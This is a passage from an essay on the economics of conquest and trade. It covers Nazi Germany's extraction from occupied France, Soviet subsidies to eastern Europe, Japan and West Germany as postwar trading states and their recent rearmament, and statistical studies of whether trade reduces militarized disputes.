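Germany showed much less restraint after defeating France in 1940. It charged France 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006) explain in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* that Germany left the collaborating Vichy government to raise the money. The Bank of France credited German accounts with francs, which German buyers used to pay French firms. Vichy tried to contain inflation by freezing wages, rationing goods and pressing banks to buy government bonds. A French finance inspector later said that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". Angell had expected looting to destroy a country's credit system, but Germany kept the banks open and collected its tribute through them.

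| Year | French payments (billion francs) | Share of official GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Germany occupied France for only part of 1940 and 1944. Official GDP also leaves out a large black market, so the payments' true shares of GDP were lower. Adjusted for inflation, the payments still totaled 111% of France's 1939 GDP, more than four times the burden of the 1871 indemnity. The 50 billion marks in reparations that the Allies seriously expected from Germany after the First World War equaled 83% of a year's German GDP, and Germany defaulted.

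Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments were equivalent to a 16% cut in French consumption for twenty years, and the drafting of workers to Germany added to the burden. They describe their estimates as lower bounds in the published version, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008). The Wilson Quarterly (2008) quotes their conclusion that France probably paid the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

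Occupying France cost Germany little by comparison. In mid-1942 Germany had fewer than 3,000 of its own police in the occupied zone, because French police and officials did most of the work. *Paying for Hitler's War* cites research showing that a considerable share of the French "occupation" payments funded the war on the eastern front. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, and by 1943 half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort. Denmark, which Germany treated more leniently, delivered only about a tenth of its output.

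In *Occupied Economies*, Klemann and Kudryashov distinguish countries that Germany mostly plundered from those where it kept production going. Klemann sets out their figures in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*. The amounts in the table are in German Reichsmarks (RM) and exclude unpaid booty and forced labour.

| Region | Contribution (billion RM) | Contribution per head (RM) | Non-Jewish civilian deaths, share of pre-war population |
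|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 75.6 | 1,170 | 0.6% |
| Balkans | 4.5 | 420 | 3.1% |
| Eastern Europe | 9.3 | 90 | 6.7% |

Western Europe was a little over twice as rich per head as eastern Europe before the war, but it contributed thirteen times as much per head. This gap fits Liberman's claim about surplus and control, though modernity was not the only difference between the regions. There was little fighting in the west between June 1940 and June 1944, while armies in the east foraged as they advanced and destroyed what they could not take as they retreated. Nazi racism also made German rule far more murderous in the east. Klemann thinks racism mattered less to the economic outcome than productivity and distance from the front, because Germany gave the Czechs, whose factories were useful, better rations than other Slavic peoples. Unlimited violence brought in less than controlled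 violence, so ruthlessness helps a conqueror only when it leaves people able to work.

### Was a vassal worth half an ally?

Including booty and forced labour, Germany took RM118.2 billion from occupied Europe, or 28.6% of the cost of its war effort. Scherner and White put foreign funding at between a quarter and a third of war costs. In *solicitous dictatorship*, Tooze summarises the historian Götz Aly as finding that plunder paid for 70% of the war and ordinary Germans for only 10%. But Aly's calculation leaves out most of the German state's domestic borrowing, which financed about half of the war.

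The lower figure allows a rough check on Liberman's estimate. If occupied Europe supplied RM118 billion, Germany supplied about RM295 billion itself. The occupied economies were together about twice the size of Germany's before the war, so they would have supplied RM590 billion at the German rate. The RM118 billion they did supply puts cumulativity at only 20%.

Cumulativity was higher in western Europe. The economies there were 86% as large as Germany's and would have supplied RM254 billion at the same rate. They supplied RM75.6 billion, which gives a cumulativity of 30%. Germany held them for only about four of the more than five years of war, and adjusting for this raises the figure to nearly 40%. Including a share of the booty and forced labour would raise it further, while deducting the cost of holding the territory would lower it. Liberman's 50% therefore looks somewhat high as an average,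 though the Netherlands, which paid RM1,667 per head, probably came close.

Norway paid even more per head, RM2,379, but payments can overstate an occupier's gain. Germany spent much of this money on fortifications against an Allied landing and on the more than 300,000 troops it kept in Norway, a country of about three million people.

France paid only RM955 per head, mainly because French mines produced less coal and Germany would not spare enough of its own coal and raw materials to keep French factories running. Sabotage was a smaller factor. Germany also took workers from the factories, and by 1943 about 1.4 million French people, including prisoners of war, were working in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. Across western Europe, two people went into hiding for each one that Germany took, so the occupied economies lost much more from the policy than Germany gained.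 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, eventually protected some French factories from the labour draft because he needed their output.

People also hid goods. Dutch farmers produced perhaps 20% to 25% of their output outside official control, which limited what Germany could take but also kept people fed and able to work. The Dutch economy shrank by 14%, counting a modest allowance for such production, and Dutch factories had substantially more capacity in 1945 than in 1940. Legal economic activity in France fell by about half. Germany took more than half of France's recorded output in 1943. A conqueror may not be able to take that much for long, and four years of occupation was too short to show whether it could.

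Brooks also objects that Liberman studied only conquered countries. A population that fights hard against invasion may stay free, so the sample could overrepresent populations that were also unlikely to resist occupation. Brooks doubts that Germany could have subdued Britain as easily as France. The objection is a fair warning against generalising from the sample, but Britain survived partly because of the sea, and Germany overran Norway and the Netherlands before popular determination could make much difference.

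### Japan's colonies

Japan held its colonies for much longer and had more reason to invest in them. It annexed Korea in 1910, when the country was overwhelmingly agricultural. By the 1930s Korea was sending nearly half its rice harvest to Japan, and its manufacturing had grown by almost 10% a year. In 1919 more than a million Koreans joined independence protests, and Japanese forces killed at least several hundred of them. After that, two army divisions and about 20,000 police, roughly four in ten of them Korean, controlled a population of more than 20 million.

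Japan's colonies differed in how much money they needed from Japan. Taiwan's colonial government stopped needing money from Tokyo in 1905, but Korea's received a subsidy almost every year. Manchuria supplied coal, iron and soybeans, but for most of the 1930s it bought more from Japan than it sold there, and Japanese capital covered the difference. Japan was building industry it expected to use for decades, but it lost all of it in 1945.

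Liberman counts Japan's empire as a success for the conqueror. The empire is good evidence that repression and economic growth can go together, but weaker evidence that invaders can exploit a modern economy, because Japan built most of the empire's modern industry itself.

### Soviet rule in eastern Europe

After 1945 the Soviet Union removed factories, railway track and goods from its zone of Germany and took reparations from Hungary and Romania. The economist Paul Marer estimated that eastern Europe gave up about $14 billion in the first decade or so, roughly what the United States gave western Europe under the Marshall Plan. Most of it came from East Germany, and Brooks argues that the Soviets got little from the other countries.

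By the 1970s the flow may have reversed. The economists Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous argued that the Soviet Union was subsidising its satellites through the prices it set. If it shipped oil worth $100 on the world market and accepted machinery that would fetch $60 there, the trade would balance on paper, but the Soviet Union would have given away $40. They put this implicit subsidy at between $5.3 billion and $6.3 billion a year from 1974 to 1978. *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* compares the prices in Poland's trade with the Soviet Union and with the West in 1980, and suggests that Moscow was subsidising its satellites in return for military, political and ideological support.

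Critics offered a less political explanation. Countries in a closed trading bloc often pay each other more than world prices for manufactured goods, so calculations could show a Soviet loss even if the Soviet Union did not intend to subsidise anyone. In that case, trade between other members, such as Poland and Hungary, should show the same distorted prices. Marer also thought Marrese and Vanous had marked down eastern European machinery too heavily. If the machinery in the example above would have fetched $80, the subsidy would be half as large.

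According to a CIA assessment from the Gorbachev years, rising oil prices in the 1970s let Moscow draw a growing net flow of goods from eastern Europe. But Moscow still charged less than the world price for its oil, accepted shoddy goods and let its satellites run large trade deficits, so it got less than it could have earned by selling the oil elsewhere.

Liberman accepts that the subsidies were large but argues that eastern European countries spent even more on armed forces that served Soviet purposes. Brooks replies that nobody could be sure those armies would fight for Moscow, which had invaded Hungary and Czechoslovakia. He cites an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that the Soviet empire cost as much as 3% of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64% of that spent in eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report shocked the Soviet premier by putting the annual subsidy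 to these allies at $17 billion.

Brooks has the stronger argument in this case. The Soviet Union profited from East Germany at first, but control seems to have become a burden over the decades. Soviet rule imposed central planning, and by 1989 East German workers produced less than half as much as West German workers. Although the Soviet Union could suppress open resistance, it could not make its satellites as productive as market economies.

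### Revenue and the cost of the war

Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of winning the territory and of fighting other countries afterwards, so they can show revenue from a conquest even when the war as a whole is a disaster. He concedes that these costs "make most efforts at expansion dangerous and unprofitable", a passage Danchev quotes against him.

The RM75.6 billion that Germany took from Western Europe was more than it spent on its armed forces in the financial year that began in April 1940. If the war had ended in the summer of 1940 and Germany had kept its conquests, they might well have paid for themselves. But Britain fought on, Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and by the time Germany lost the war, Germans had paid some RM295 billion for it.

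Defeat also shortened the time in which occupiers could profit from their conquests. In the first section's example, V was 400 because the gains lasted forever. If other powers take the territory back after four years, V falls to about 74. That is below the war's cost of 100, so attacking would lose money even if victory were certain.

Liberman's evidence weakens condition 2 for rich countries in this period, though Brooks argues that changes in production have since reduced what a conqueror can take. Andrew Kosenko and Liberman write in *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine* (2025) that a conqueror's gains depend chiefly on how much the invasion destroys and how many people resist or flee. The 1940 campaign in France was short, and the country kept most of its workers and factories.

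Trade still matters in Liberman's account because a country that conquers its neighbours may lose its markets elsewhere. If other countries have already closed those markets, the conqueror has less to lose, so he expects protectionism to make wars of conquest more likely.

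## Japan and West Germany as trading states after 1945

Germany and Japan had gone to war partly for land and raw materials, and defeat left them with less of both. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory and Japan lost its whole empire, while millions of refugees and returning settlers crowded into what remained. Yet by the late 1960s Japan and West Germany had the largest economies in the non-communist world after the United States.

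Japan and West Germany are the leading examples in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986), by the American political scientist Richard Rosecrance. In his terms, a territorial state measures its success by land and tries to produce everything it needs at home. A trading state seeks wealth and standing through exports, specialises in what it does best and accepts depending on others for the rest. According to Kirkus Reviews (1985), he called Japan "a kind of Venice" and West Germany a descendant of the Hanseatic League, a medieval association of merchant towns.

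Rosecrance expected other countries to copy Japan and West Germany. Modern weapons and hostile populations had made conquest more expensive, while trade had become more rewarding. Many of the new states that emerged from the European empires were also too small to supply themselves. The trading strategy did spread, though debt was a major reason. According to *Political Systems*, an encyclopedia article, developing countries that had borrowed heavily had to export manufactured goods in the 1980s to repay their loans.

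He also thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were falling behind in trade because they focused too much on territory and arms. The Soviet Union did collapse, but after 1990 Japan stagnated despite still spending very little on its armed forces, and the United States pulled ahead.

### Growth under American protection

Shigeru Yoshida, Japan's prime minister for most of the years from 1946 to 1954, chose to rebuild the economy and leave most of the country's defence to the United States. Under a treaty signed in 1951, American forces kept their bases in Japan after the occupation ended. The Americans soon wanted a Japanese army of more than 300,000 men. Yoshida's envoy, Hayato Ikeda, offered 180,000 in 1953, citing the 1947 constitution, which renounces war and which American officials had largely drafted. Yoshida meant the arrangement to be temporary, and the realist Kenneth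 Waltz notes in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that Yoshida wanted Japan to prepare gradually to become self-reliant.

In 1960 a revised treaty with the United States provoked enormous protests in Japan, and the prime minister resigned. His successor, Ikeda, shifted attention to the economy by promising to double its size in ten years, which required growth of 7.2% a year. Japan reached the goal in less than seven years.

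West Germany could not keep its forces as small as Japan's, because Soviet armies stood across the border and its allies wanted German soldiers. It joined NATO in 1955 and built armed forces of nearly half a million. To gain its allies' trust, it placed its combat forces under NATO command and promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

| | Japan | West Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth, 1950 to 1973 | 9% a year | 6% a year |
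| Goods exports, share of output, 1973 | 9% | 19% |
| Goods exports, share of output, 1985 | 13% | 29% |
| Defence spending, share of output, 1970 | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Defence spending, share of output, 1985 | 1.0% | 3.2% |

In 1973 Japan's exports and imports together came to less than a fifth of its output, about half the German figure for 1913. Trade's share of output therefore can't explain why Japan stayed at peace when imperial Germany had not.

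### Coal and steel

In May 1950 Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel under a common authority. He said this would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", because neither could secretly use the industries to make weapons. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them in the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952.

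The members abolished tariffs and quotas on coal, iron ore and steel. They gave a High Authority the power to fine firms that charged foreign customers more than domestic ones, and set up a court to settle disputes. France gained dependable access to the Ruhr coal that it had sent troops to collect in 1923, and West Germany escaped the controls that the Allies had imposed on the Ruhr. The Community was an attempt to meet conditions 4 and 5 by treaty. Each side could expect the trade to last because it had somewhere to complain if the other cheated.

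The Saar, a coal-mining region that France had separated from Germany after the war, tested the new relationship. In 1955 its voters rejected a plan to keep it separate from West Germany. France let it rejoin West Germany in 1957 in return for coal deliveries and German help with a canal on the Moselle. The six members formed a wider common market in 1958, and by 1970 the share of West German exports going to the other five had risen from 27% to 40%.

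Waltz thinks this trade was mostly a result of peace between France and Germany, not its cause, because goods and capital flow freely where peace already looks secure. He points out that the regions of Yugoslavia and of the Soviet Union depended on each other more closely than separate countries do, and both states still broke up.

The order of events supports him, since NATO was a year old when Schuman made his proposal and American troops were already in West Germany, which had no army of its own until 1955. But Schuman made it because many French people still feared a German revival. The Community gave France a reason to permit that revival, and so strengthened the peace that the Americans had already made.

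### The oil shock of 1973

In 1973, Japan imported nearly all its oil, which supplied about three-quarters of its energy. West Germany imported about 95% of its oil, which met more than half of its energy needs. That October, Arab producers began cutting output to punish countries that supported Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. By January, the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

Both governments turned to diplomacy. In November West Germany and its European partners called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967. Japan made a similar statement two weeks later, against American advice, and sent its deputy prime minister around the Middle East with offers of aid. On 25 December the Arab producers reclassified Japan as a friendly country.

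Paying for the oil was harder, as Japan's bill for crude rose from about $6 billion in 1973 to about $19 billion in 1974, an increase worth nearly 3% of its output. Consumer prices rose by more than 20%, and the economy shrank for the first time since the 1940s. But Japan's exports also grew, from about $37 billion to $55 billion, partly because oil producers were spending their new income on ships, steel and machinery. West Germany's trade surplus widened from DM33 billion to DM51 billion. Efficiency took longer to improve, but by 1985 Japan was burning roughly a fifth less oil than in 1973, with an economy about 50% larger.

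Japan chose war when it faced the loss of its oil in 1941 and kept trading in 1973, but the two shocks were too different for this to be a clear victory for the trading strategy. In 1974 Japan still imported about 96% as much crude as the year before. It could recover its good standing with Arab exporters by making a statement about Israel, whereas in 1941 it would have had to withdraw from China. Condition 4 had failed in 1941 but still held in 1973, although oil cost more.

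Japan and West Germany also had no means of seizing an oil field in the Gulf. With p close to zero, attack is a bad choice whatever trade is worth. The United States had the means, and its secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, said publicly that he could not rule out force if the industrial world faced "actual strangulation". The crisis is good evidence that rich importers can adapt to a very large price rise, but not of what either country would have done with a strong navy and no ally.

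### What made the strategy possible

Defeat gave both countries a reason to try something new, but Germany's defeat in 1918 had not stopped it from going to war again 21 years later. After 1945 the Allies went much further, disbanding both countries' armed forces and removing the officers who had dominated Japan's government, which helped greatly to meet condition 6. Defeat and occupation explain how the trading strategy began better than they explain why both countries kept to it for decades after regaining independence.

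The American guarantee continued after the occupation. Its most obvious benefit was lower military spending, but the effect on growth is easy to exaggerate. If three yen of investment add one yen to yearly output, spending an extra 4% of output on arms every year, all of it taken from investment, would have lowered Japan's growth by about 1.3 percentage points, from 9% a year to nearly 8%. West Germany spent about that share of its output on arms and still grew at 6% a year.

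The guarantee mattered more because it reduced fear. A recovering Germany could not credibly promise France that it would never use its new strength, which is the commitment problem Fearon describes. American troops and NATO command made the promise believable by making it hard to break. The troops also protected West Germany from the Soviet Union. Rosecrance later made this point central to his argument. *International security and the virtual state* (Rosecrance, 2002) says trading countries can prosper only if "shield powers" hold off predators, just as ranchers need someone to deal with rustlers. His 1986 book had already assumed a tolerable balance of military power, according to Kirkus Reviews, so this was more a change of emphasis than a retreat.

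The United States also opened markets. When Japan joined the world trade agreement, GATT, in 1955 with American sponsorship, 14 countries, including Britain and France, refused to apply GATT rules to Japanese goods. The United States kept buying them, and by 1970 it took about 30% of Japan's exports. Its navy controlled the routes by which Japan's oil and ore arrived. In the first section's example, attack was better than insecure trade but not better than secure trade, so a protector who makes trade secure can make it the better choice even if it is no more profitable each year.

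Many Japanese and Germans also wanted nothing more to do with war, and in 1976 Japan's cabinet limited defence spending to 1% of national product, a limit that held for a decade. But antimilitarism was easier to sustain under American protection, and Japanese officials kept open the option of nuclear weapons. A secret 1969 foreign ministry report, which Waltz quotes, recommended that Japan keep the economic and technical capacity to build them. Places, Images, Times & Transformations' *Japan as a Great Power* argues that Japan could live tolerably as a peaceful trading state only because others believed it might rearm if they pushed it too hard.

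Conquest was in any case hopeless for most of this period, because the Soviet Union and China held or guarded most of what Germany and Japan had lost, and both had nuclear weapons by 1964. Eastern Europe in the 1990s is a more informative case. Between the end of the Warsaw Pact in 1991 and its own entry into NATO in 1999, Poland had no great-power guarantee, a much larger German neighbour, and extensive lands that had been German until 1945. Germany confirmed the border by treaty in 1990 and became Poland's largest trading partner. Germany was still bound by its alliance and would have alienated all its allies by threatening Poland, so this case doesn't test the effect of trade alone. But no German government showed any sign of wanting the land back, which suggests that by then Germany no longer saw territory as a source of wealth.

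### The forecast that both would rearm

Realists did not expect such restraint to last. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz named Japan, China, and Germany or a west European state as the likely new great powers. He called it a "structural anomaly" for a country with a great power's economy to choose not to become a great power. He expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons as memories of the war faded, because its neighbours had them and its trade disputes with the United States made American protection look less reliable. In *Thinking the Once-Unthinkable* (Los Angeles Times, 1992), another realist, John Mearsheimer, said that a good number of Germans privately agreed it was only a matter of time before their country had nuclear weapons.

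Waltz's forecast looked wrong for thirty years. German defence spending fell from 2.8% of output in 1990 to 1.2% in 2014, and Japan's stayed near 1%. Waltz repeated the forecast in 2000 but said that theory could not predict how long a new balance of power would take to form. Without a time limit, the forecast is very hard to refute, and a theory that allows thirty years of the opposite behaviour is little help in predicting what a particular government will do.

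Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed both countries' policies. Germany had bought Soviet and then Russian gas since 1973, hoping that trade would improve relations with its supplier, and by 2021 Russia provided more than half of its gas imports. Within days of the invasion, the German government announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces. The draft budget for 2027 raised defence spending to €139.4 billion, the most since the Cold War (Hausding, *Deutlicher Anstieg bei den Verteidigungsausgaben*, 2026). This is close to 3% of output and a quarter of planned federal spending, which Hausding's *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant* (2026) puts at €555.94 billion. The Bundestag approved the budget on 27 November (Euronews, *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn*, 2026). Höller's *German defense minister sees smooth sailing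 in parliament* (2026) suggests that the minister had expected little trouble there, so antimilitarism was evidently a weaker restraint than it had once seemed.

Japan's defence ministry requested a record 8.84 trillion yen for fiscal 2027, according to Xinhua's *Japan's FY2027 budget requests hit record 915 bln USD* (2026). Bell's *Japan lodges 2027 draft budget request* (2026) gives the figure as 8.89 trillion. Some items have no price yet, and the final sum could reach about 10 trillion. Xinhua's *What is Japan seeking with another record defense budget request?* (2026) reports that Japan brought forward its target of spending 2% of GDP on defence from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2025, and that the ruling party has cited countries spending more than 3%. Some of the money will buy long-range missiles that can strike bases in other countries.

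German officials say they are arming because Russia might be able to attack a NATO country by 2029 and because Europe can rely less on the United States. Japan's 2022 security strategy names China as its greatest strategic challenge and cites North Korea and Russia as well. These are close to the pressures Waltz described, so he was right about what would motivate the two countries, though not about when. Neither has built nuclear weapons, and neither says it needs more territory or its own source of raw materials.

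American force made trade safe for Japan and West Germany, and without it conditions 4 and 5 would probably have failed in the 1950s. Trade could still have been important. The Soviet Union also protected its allies and kept them from fighting one another, but those allies had poorer markets and left as soon as they could. Japan and West Germany prospered enough to have little reason to want a different arrangement, and when American protection began to look doubtful, they spent more on defending what they had.

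How neighbours respond to the new weapons depends heavily on condition 5. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania at the request of its government, which trusts Germany as an ally. China and Japan are not allied, and Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes Japan's missiles as a step towards remilitarisation, even though China is Japan's largest trading partner.

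## Statistical tests of whether trade prevents war, 1980 to 2026

As Fordham's objection to Copeland shows, studying crises and wars can miss the times when trade kept the peace. Researchers try to solve this in statistical studies by including years without clashes. Their usual unit is the dyad-year, one pair of states (a dyad) in one year. France and Germany in 1962 are one observation, and France and Bolivia in 1962 are another. For each observation, researchers record how much the two countries traded, how far apart they are, whether they were allies or democracies, and whether they clashed. A regression then estimates how the chance of a clash changes with trade when the other recorded factors stay the same.

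Most studies take their conflict data from the Correlates of War project, which lists militarized disputes, meaning threats, displays or uses of force between states. Mobilising troops is a display of force, and a blockade is a use of force. The project rates the hostility of each dispute up to level 5, a war with at least 1,000 military deaths. Studies include disputes short of war because states have fought fewer than 150 wars with each other since 1815. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) counts everything from a display of force upwards. For 1950 to 2000 it reports 2,390 cases among 536,381 dyad-years (one pair of countries in one year), a rate of 0.45% a year. The rate was about 5% for countries less than 1,000 km apart and 0.3% for those farther apart.

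### Why cause is hard to establish

If pairs of countries that trade more also clash less, one possible reason is that clashes cut trade. Martin and colleagues estimate that a dispute lowers trade by 20% to 38% in the year it happens, and that trade takes about 17 years to recover fully. Russia bought 25.7% of Ukraine's exports in 2012 but 9.9% in 2016, after the fighting of 2014.

Trade may partly reflect how well two governments get on, because hostility can reduce it even without fighting. *Rivalries, War, and Trade* (Garfinkel, Linask and Zylkin, 2025), which uses data for 1950 to 2019, finds that countries trade less when they see each other as military threats, apart from any damage done by actual wars. *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade* (Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui, 2026) estimates that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half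 of it between the United States and China. Disputes between friendly countries can also reduce trade. Thoenig cites a study which found that French opposition to the Iraq war in 2002 and 2003 reduced trade between France and the United States by about 9%.

Ignoring distance can bias a study in the opposite direction, making trade look like a cause of war when the real cause is proximity. Neighbours trade heavily because transport between them is cheap, and they also have borders and minorities to quarrel over.

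*Trade, Not Troops* (2026), an opinion piece from the United Nations University, describes neural networks trained on more than a century of conflict data. Economic interdependence was the strongest predictor of peace, and the article concludes that governments should invest in trade as the main way to promote peace. But trade would predict peace just as well if it only reflected good relations, so the finding doesn't show that trade prevents war.

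### Early findings and a reversed sign

Solomon Polachek's 1980 study was the first to use a fairly large dataset, covering 841 country pairs over ten years. It counted 15 categories of hostile event, many much milder than a military clash, and found less conflict between countries that traded more. Polachek later estimated that a doubling of trade is associated with a 15% to 19% fall in net conflict (hostile events minus friendly ones).

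In the 1990s the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested whether pairs of countries that traded more had fewer militarized disputes. They divided the trade between two countries by each country's GDP and used the lower figure, reasoning that the less dependent country was more likely to start a dispute. They found that more trade went with fewer disputes, even after controlling for alliances, relative power, distance, wealth and growth, and that joint democracy had a separate effect.

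Katherine Barbieri reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, using data for 1870 to 1938. Close economic ties made disputes more likely in her study, though they had little effect on the chance of war. Barbieri had divided trade between two countries by each country's total trade and not by its GDP, which can reverse the order of two cases:

| | Output | Total trade | Trade with neighbour | Share of total trade | Share of output |
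|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5% |
| Country B | 1,000 | 600 | 120 | 20% | 12% |

Barbieri measured a country's dependence on a partner as that partner's share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett measured trade with the partner as a share of GDP. The two measures can disagree about which of two countries depends more on a neighbour. Erik Gartzke and Quan Li argued in 2003 that this difference explains the studies' conflicting results. A country that does a high share of its trade with one partner often trades little overall, and they thought such closed economies were more prone to conflict.

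Their explanation works only if openness to trade in general makes countries more peaceful, and later studies disagree about whether it does. Morelli and Sonno also compared trade within a pair to the pair's trade with everyone else, which is close to Barbieri's measure, and found that heavier dependence went with fewer disputes after 1950. The choice of denominator therefore can't fully explain why Barbieri's result differs. Barbieri's main data cover a different period, which includes the First World War, and Martin and colleagues point out that she did not control for distance.

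### Comparing each pair with itself

Oneal and Russett pooled all their observations, so most of their evidence came from comparing different pairs of countries. In *Dirty Pool*, Green, Kim and Yoon (2001) objected that pairs differ in lasting ways that no dataset records, such as old hatreds. They used fixed effects, which give each pair its own baseline. The test then checks whether India and Pakistan clash less in years when they trade more, instead of comparing them with Canada and the United States. In this test, neither trade nor joint democracy significantly reduced disputes between 1951 and 1992.

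A fixed-effects model drops every pair of states that never had a dispute, because such a pair has no variation to explain. King (2001), in *Proper Nouns and Methodological Propriety*, counted 2,877 such pairs out of 3,075, and 116 of the other 198 had only one dispute. Oneal and Russett replied in *Clear and Clean* that the results were distorted, and that it was impossible to believe the peaceful pairs held no information about the causes of war. Beck and Katz (2001), in *Throwing Out the Baby with the Bath Water*, called fixed effects almost always a bad idea for this kind of data.

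King, whom the journal had asked to sort out the quarrel, concluded that Green and his colleagues had found a serious problem but had not solved it. He thought the standard estimates were probably biased, because anyone who knows the names of the countries would expect more conflict between Iran and Iraq than between the United States and Mexico, even after accounting for everything in the dataset. But fixed effects were a poor solution because they left so few disputes to learn from. King thought researchers should instead measure the missing factors, such as historical animosity.

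He also found that the results for democracy depended heavily on the period. Undemocratic pairs were no more likely to clash than other pairs before 1985, but about six times as likely afterwards. An average over forty years could hide a similar change in the effect of trade.

### Does trade prevent conflict, or conflict prevent trade?

One way to address reverse causation is to test whether earlier trade predicts later disputes. In *Causes of Peace*, which covers 1885 to 1992, Oneal and Russett found that it did, with a larger effect for disputes in which soldiers died. This helps, but governments and merchants can anticipate disputes. If trade falls because they expect a clash, low trade will predict the clash without causing it.

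Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated two equations together, one for how conflict affects trade and one for how trade affects conflict. They found that conflict reduces trade but trade does not reduce conflict. Kim and Rousseau found the same in 2005.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalysed the data from both studies in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010). Large countries and close neighbours trade more and also clash more, so the equations for trade and for disputes both need to include size and distance. One study had left distance out of its equation for disputes, and the other had not controlled properly for size. After correcting these problems, they again found that trade reduces conflict.

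The correction is reasonable, but it shows how easily the result changes with the choice of control variables. Hegre and colleagues also cite the lost-trade argument, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

If trade between two countries makes them more peaceful, the great expansion of world trade since 1950 should have made disputes rarer. Martin and colleagues (2008) tried to explain why disputes had not clearly declined.

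Their model starts from Fearon's problem of private information, in which talks between two countries can fail because each exaggerates its strength. Exaggerating is riskier when the countries would lose more in a war, so the chance of a settlement rises with the square of their joint loss. If a joint loss of 20 gives a 50% chance of settling, a loss of 24 gives 72%.

Trade between the two countries increases this loss, but trade with third countries reduces it, because losing an enemy's exports does less harm to a country that can buy the same goods elsewhere. If other suppliers cut the loss from 20 to 16, the chance of a settlement falls from 50% to 32%. A general opening of world trade increases both kinds of trade, so it could raise or lower the chance of peace.

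To test this, the study uses trade from four years before each observation and controls for alliances, democracy, similarity of votes at the United Nations and many other factors. It then simulates the yearly risk of a dispute in 2000 for pairs less than 1,000 km apart, with trade at its actual level or at the level of 1970:

| Trade between the pair | Trade with other countries | Yearly risk of a dispute |
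|---|---|---|
| 2000 level | 2000 level | 3.31% |
| 1970 level | 2000 level | 4.63% |
| 2000 level | 1970 level | 1.93% |
| 1970 level | 1970 level | 2.74% |

By this estimate, thirty years of globalisation raised the risk for neighbours by about 20%, from 2.74% to 3.31%. The effect was very small for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

The simulation probably overstates how much trade calms relations between neighbours. In a simple regression limited to nearby pairs, doubling the trade between two countries is associated with about 8% lower odds of a dispute, and doubling their trade with others is associated with about 16% higher odds. The simulation is based on a fuller regression, in which the effect of trade varies with distance. If that regression measures distance in kilometres, as the other results suggest, its coefficients imply that doubling mutual trade lowers the odds by only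 about 1% for countries 500 km apart. With a separate baseline for each pair, as Green and his colleagues recommended, the calming effect is no longer statistically significant, but the harmful effect of trade with others remains. The study's explanation is that trade data are poor for countries in conflict.

Other researchers disagree about the effect of trade with third countries. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun analysed 243,225 observations for the same half-century and found that trade between two countries and their trade with the rest of the world both promote peace between them, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). They also found that openness to world trade promotes peace more between distant countries than between neighbours. But Vincent Vicard found that trade with third countries makes disputes more likely to escalate into war, and that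 trade between the two countries makes no significant difference.

Vicard found, as Thoenig reports, that customs unions and common markets reduced the chance that a dispute became a war by about two-thirds, even after accounting for how much the members traded. Ordinary free trade agreements had no such effect. Customs unions and common markets have shared institutions and regular meetings between leaders, which may help governments judge each other's intentions and keep their promises (condition 5). Some of the reduction may instead arise because countries that already get on are the most likely to form a common market, although Vicard tried to correct for this. A separate study covering 1958 to 2000 found that trade agreements lowered the risk of conflict between members but raised it between members and outsiders.

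### Democracies and old rivals

Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, could not reproduce the main result of Martin and colleagues for 1976 to 2014. With trade measured four years earlier, as in the original, neither kind of trade had a significant effect. Both effects reappeared with trade from the same year, but those estimates are the most exposed to reverse causation. Ito also found impossible values in one of the variables the earlier study used to isolate the effect of trade, and when he corrected them, the method no longer worked.

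His own analysis separates pairs of countries by political system. It includes a baseline for each pair and an adjustment for each country in each year, which accounts for events such as a revolution or a recession. More trade goes with fewer disputes between two democracies. The link is weaker when only one country is a democracy, and he finds no link between two authoritarian states. This is consistent with trade working through condition 6, since exporters and consumers can vote out a democratic government that ruins their business.

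Another explanation is possible. Many eastern European countries became democracies after 1989 and then joined the European Union and NATO. They began to trade more with other members as they gained allies and institutions for settling disputes. Ito's adjustments do not remove changes that are specific to a pair of countries.

The effect is also small. Ito counts 1,178 disputes in 267,344 observations, or 0.44%. He reports that doubling trade between two democracies lowers their yearly risk of a dispute by 0.05 percentage points, but his coefficient implies about 0.034 points, which is about 8% of the average risk for all pairs.

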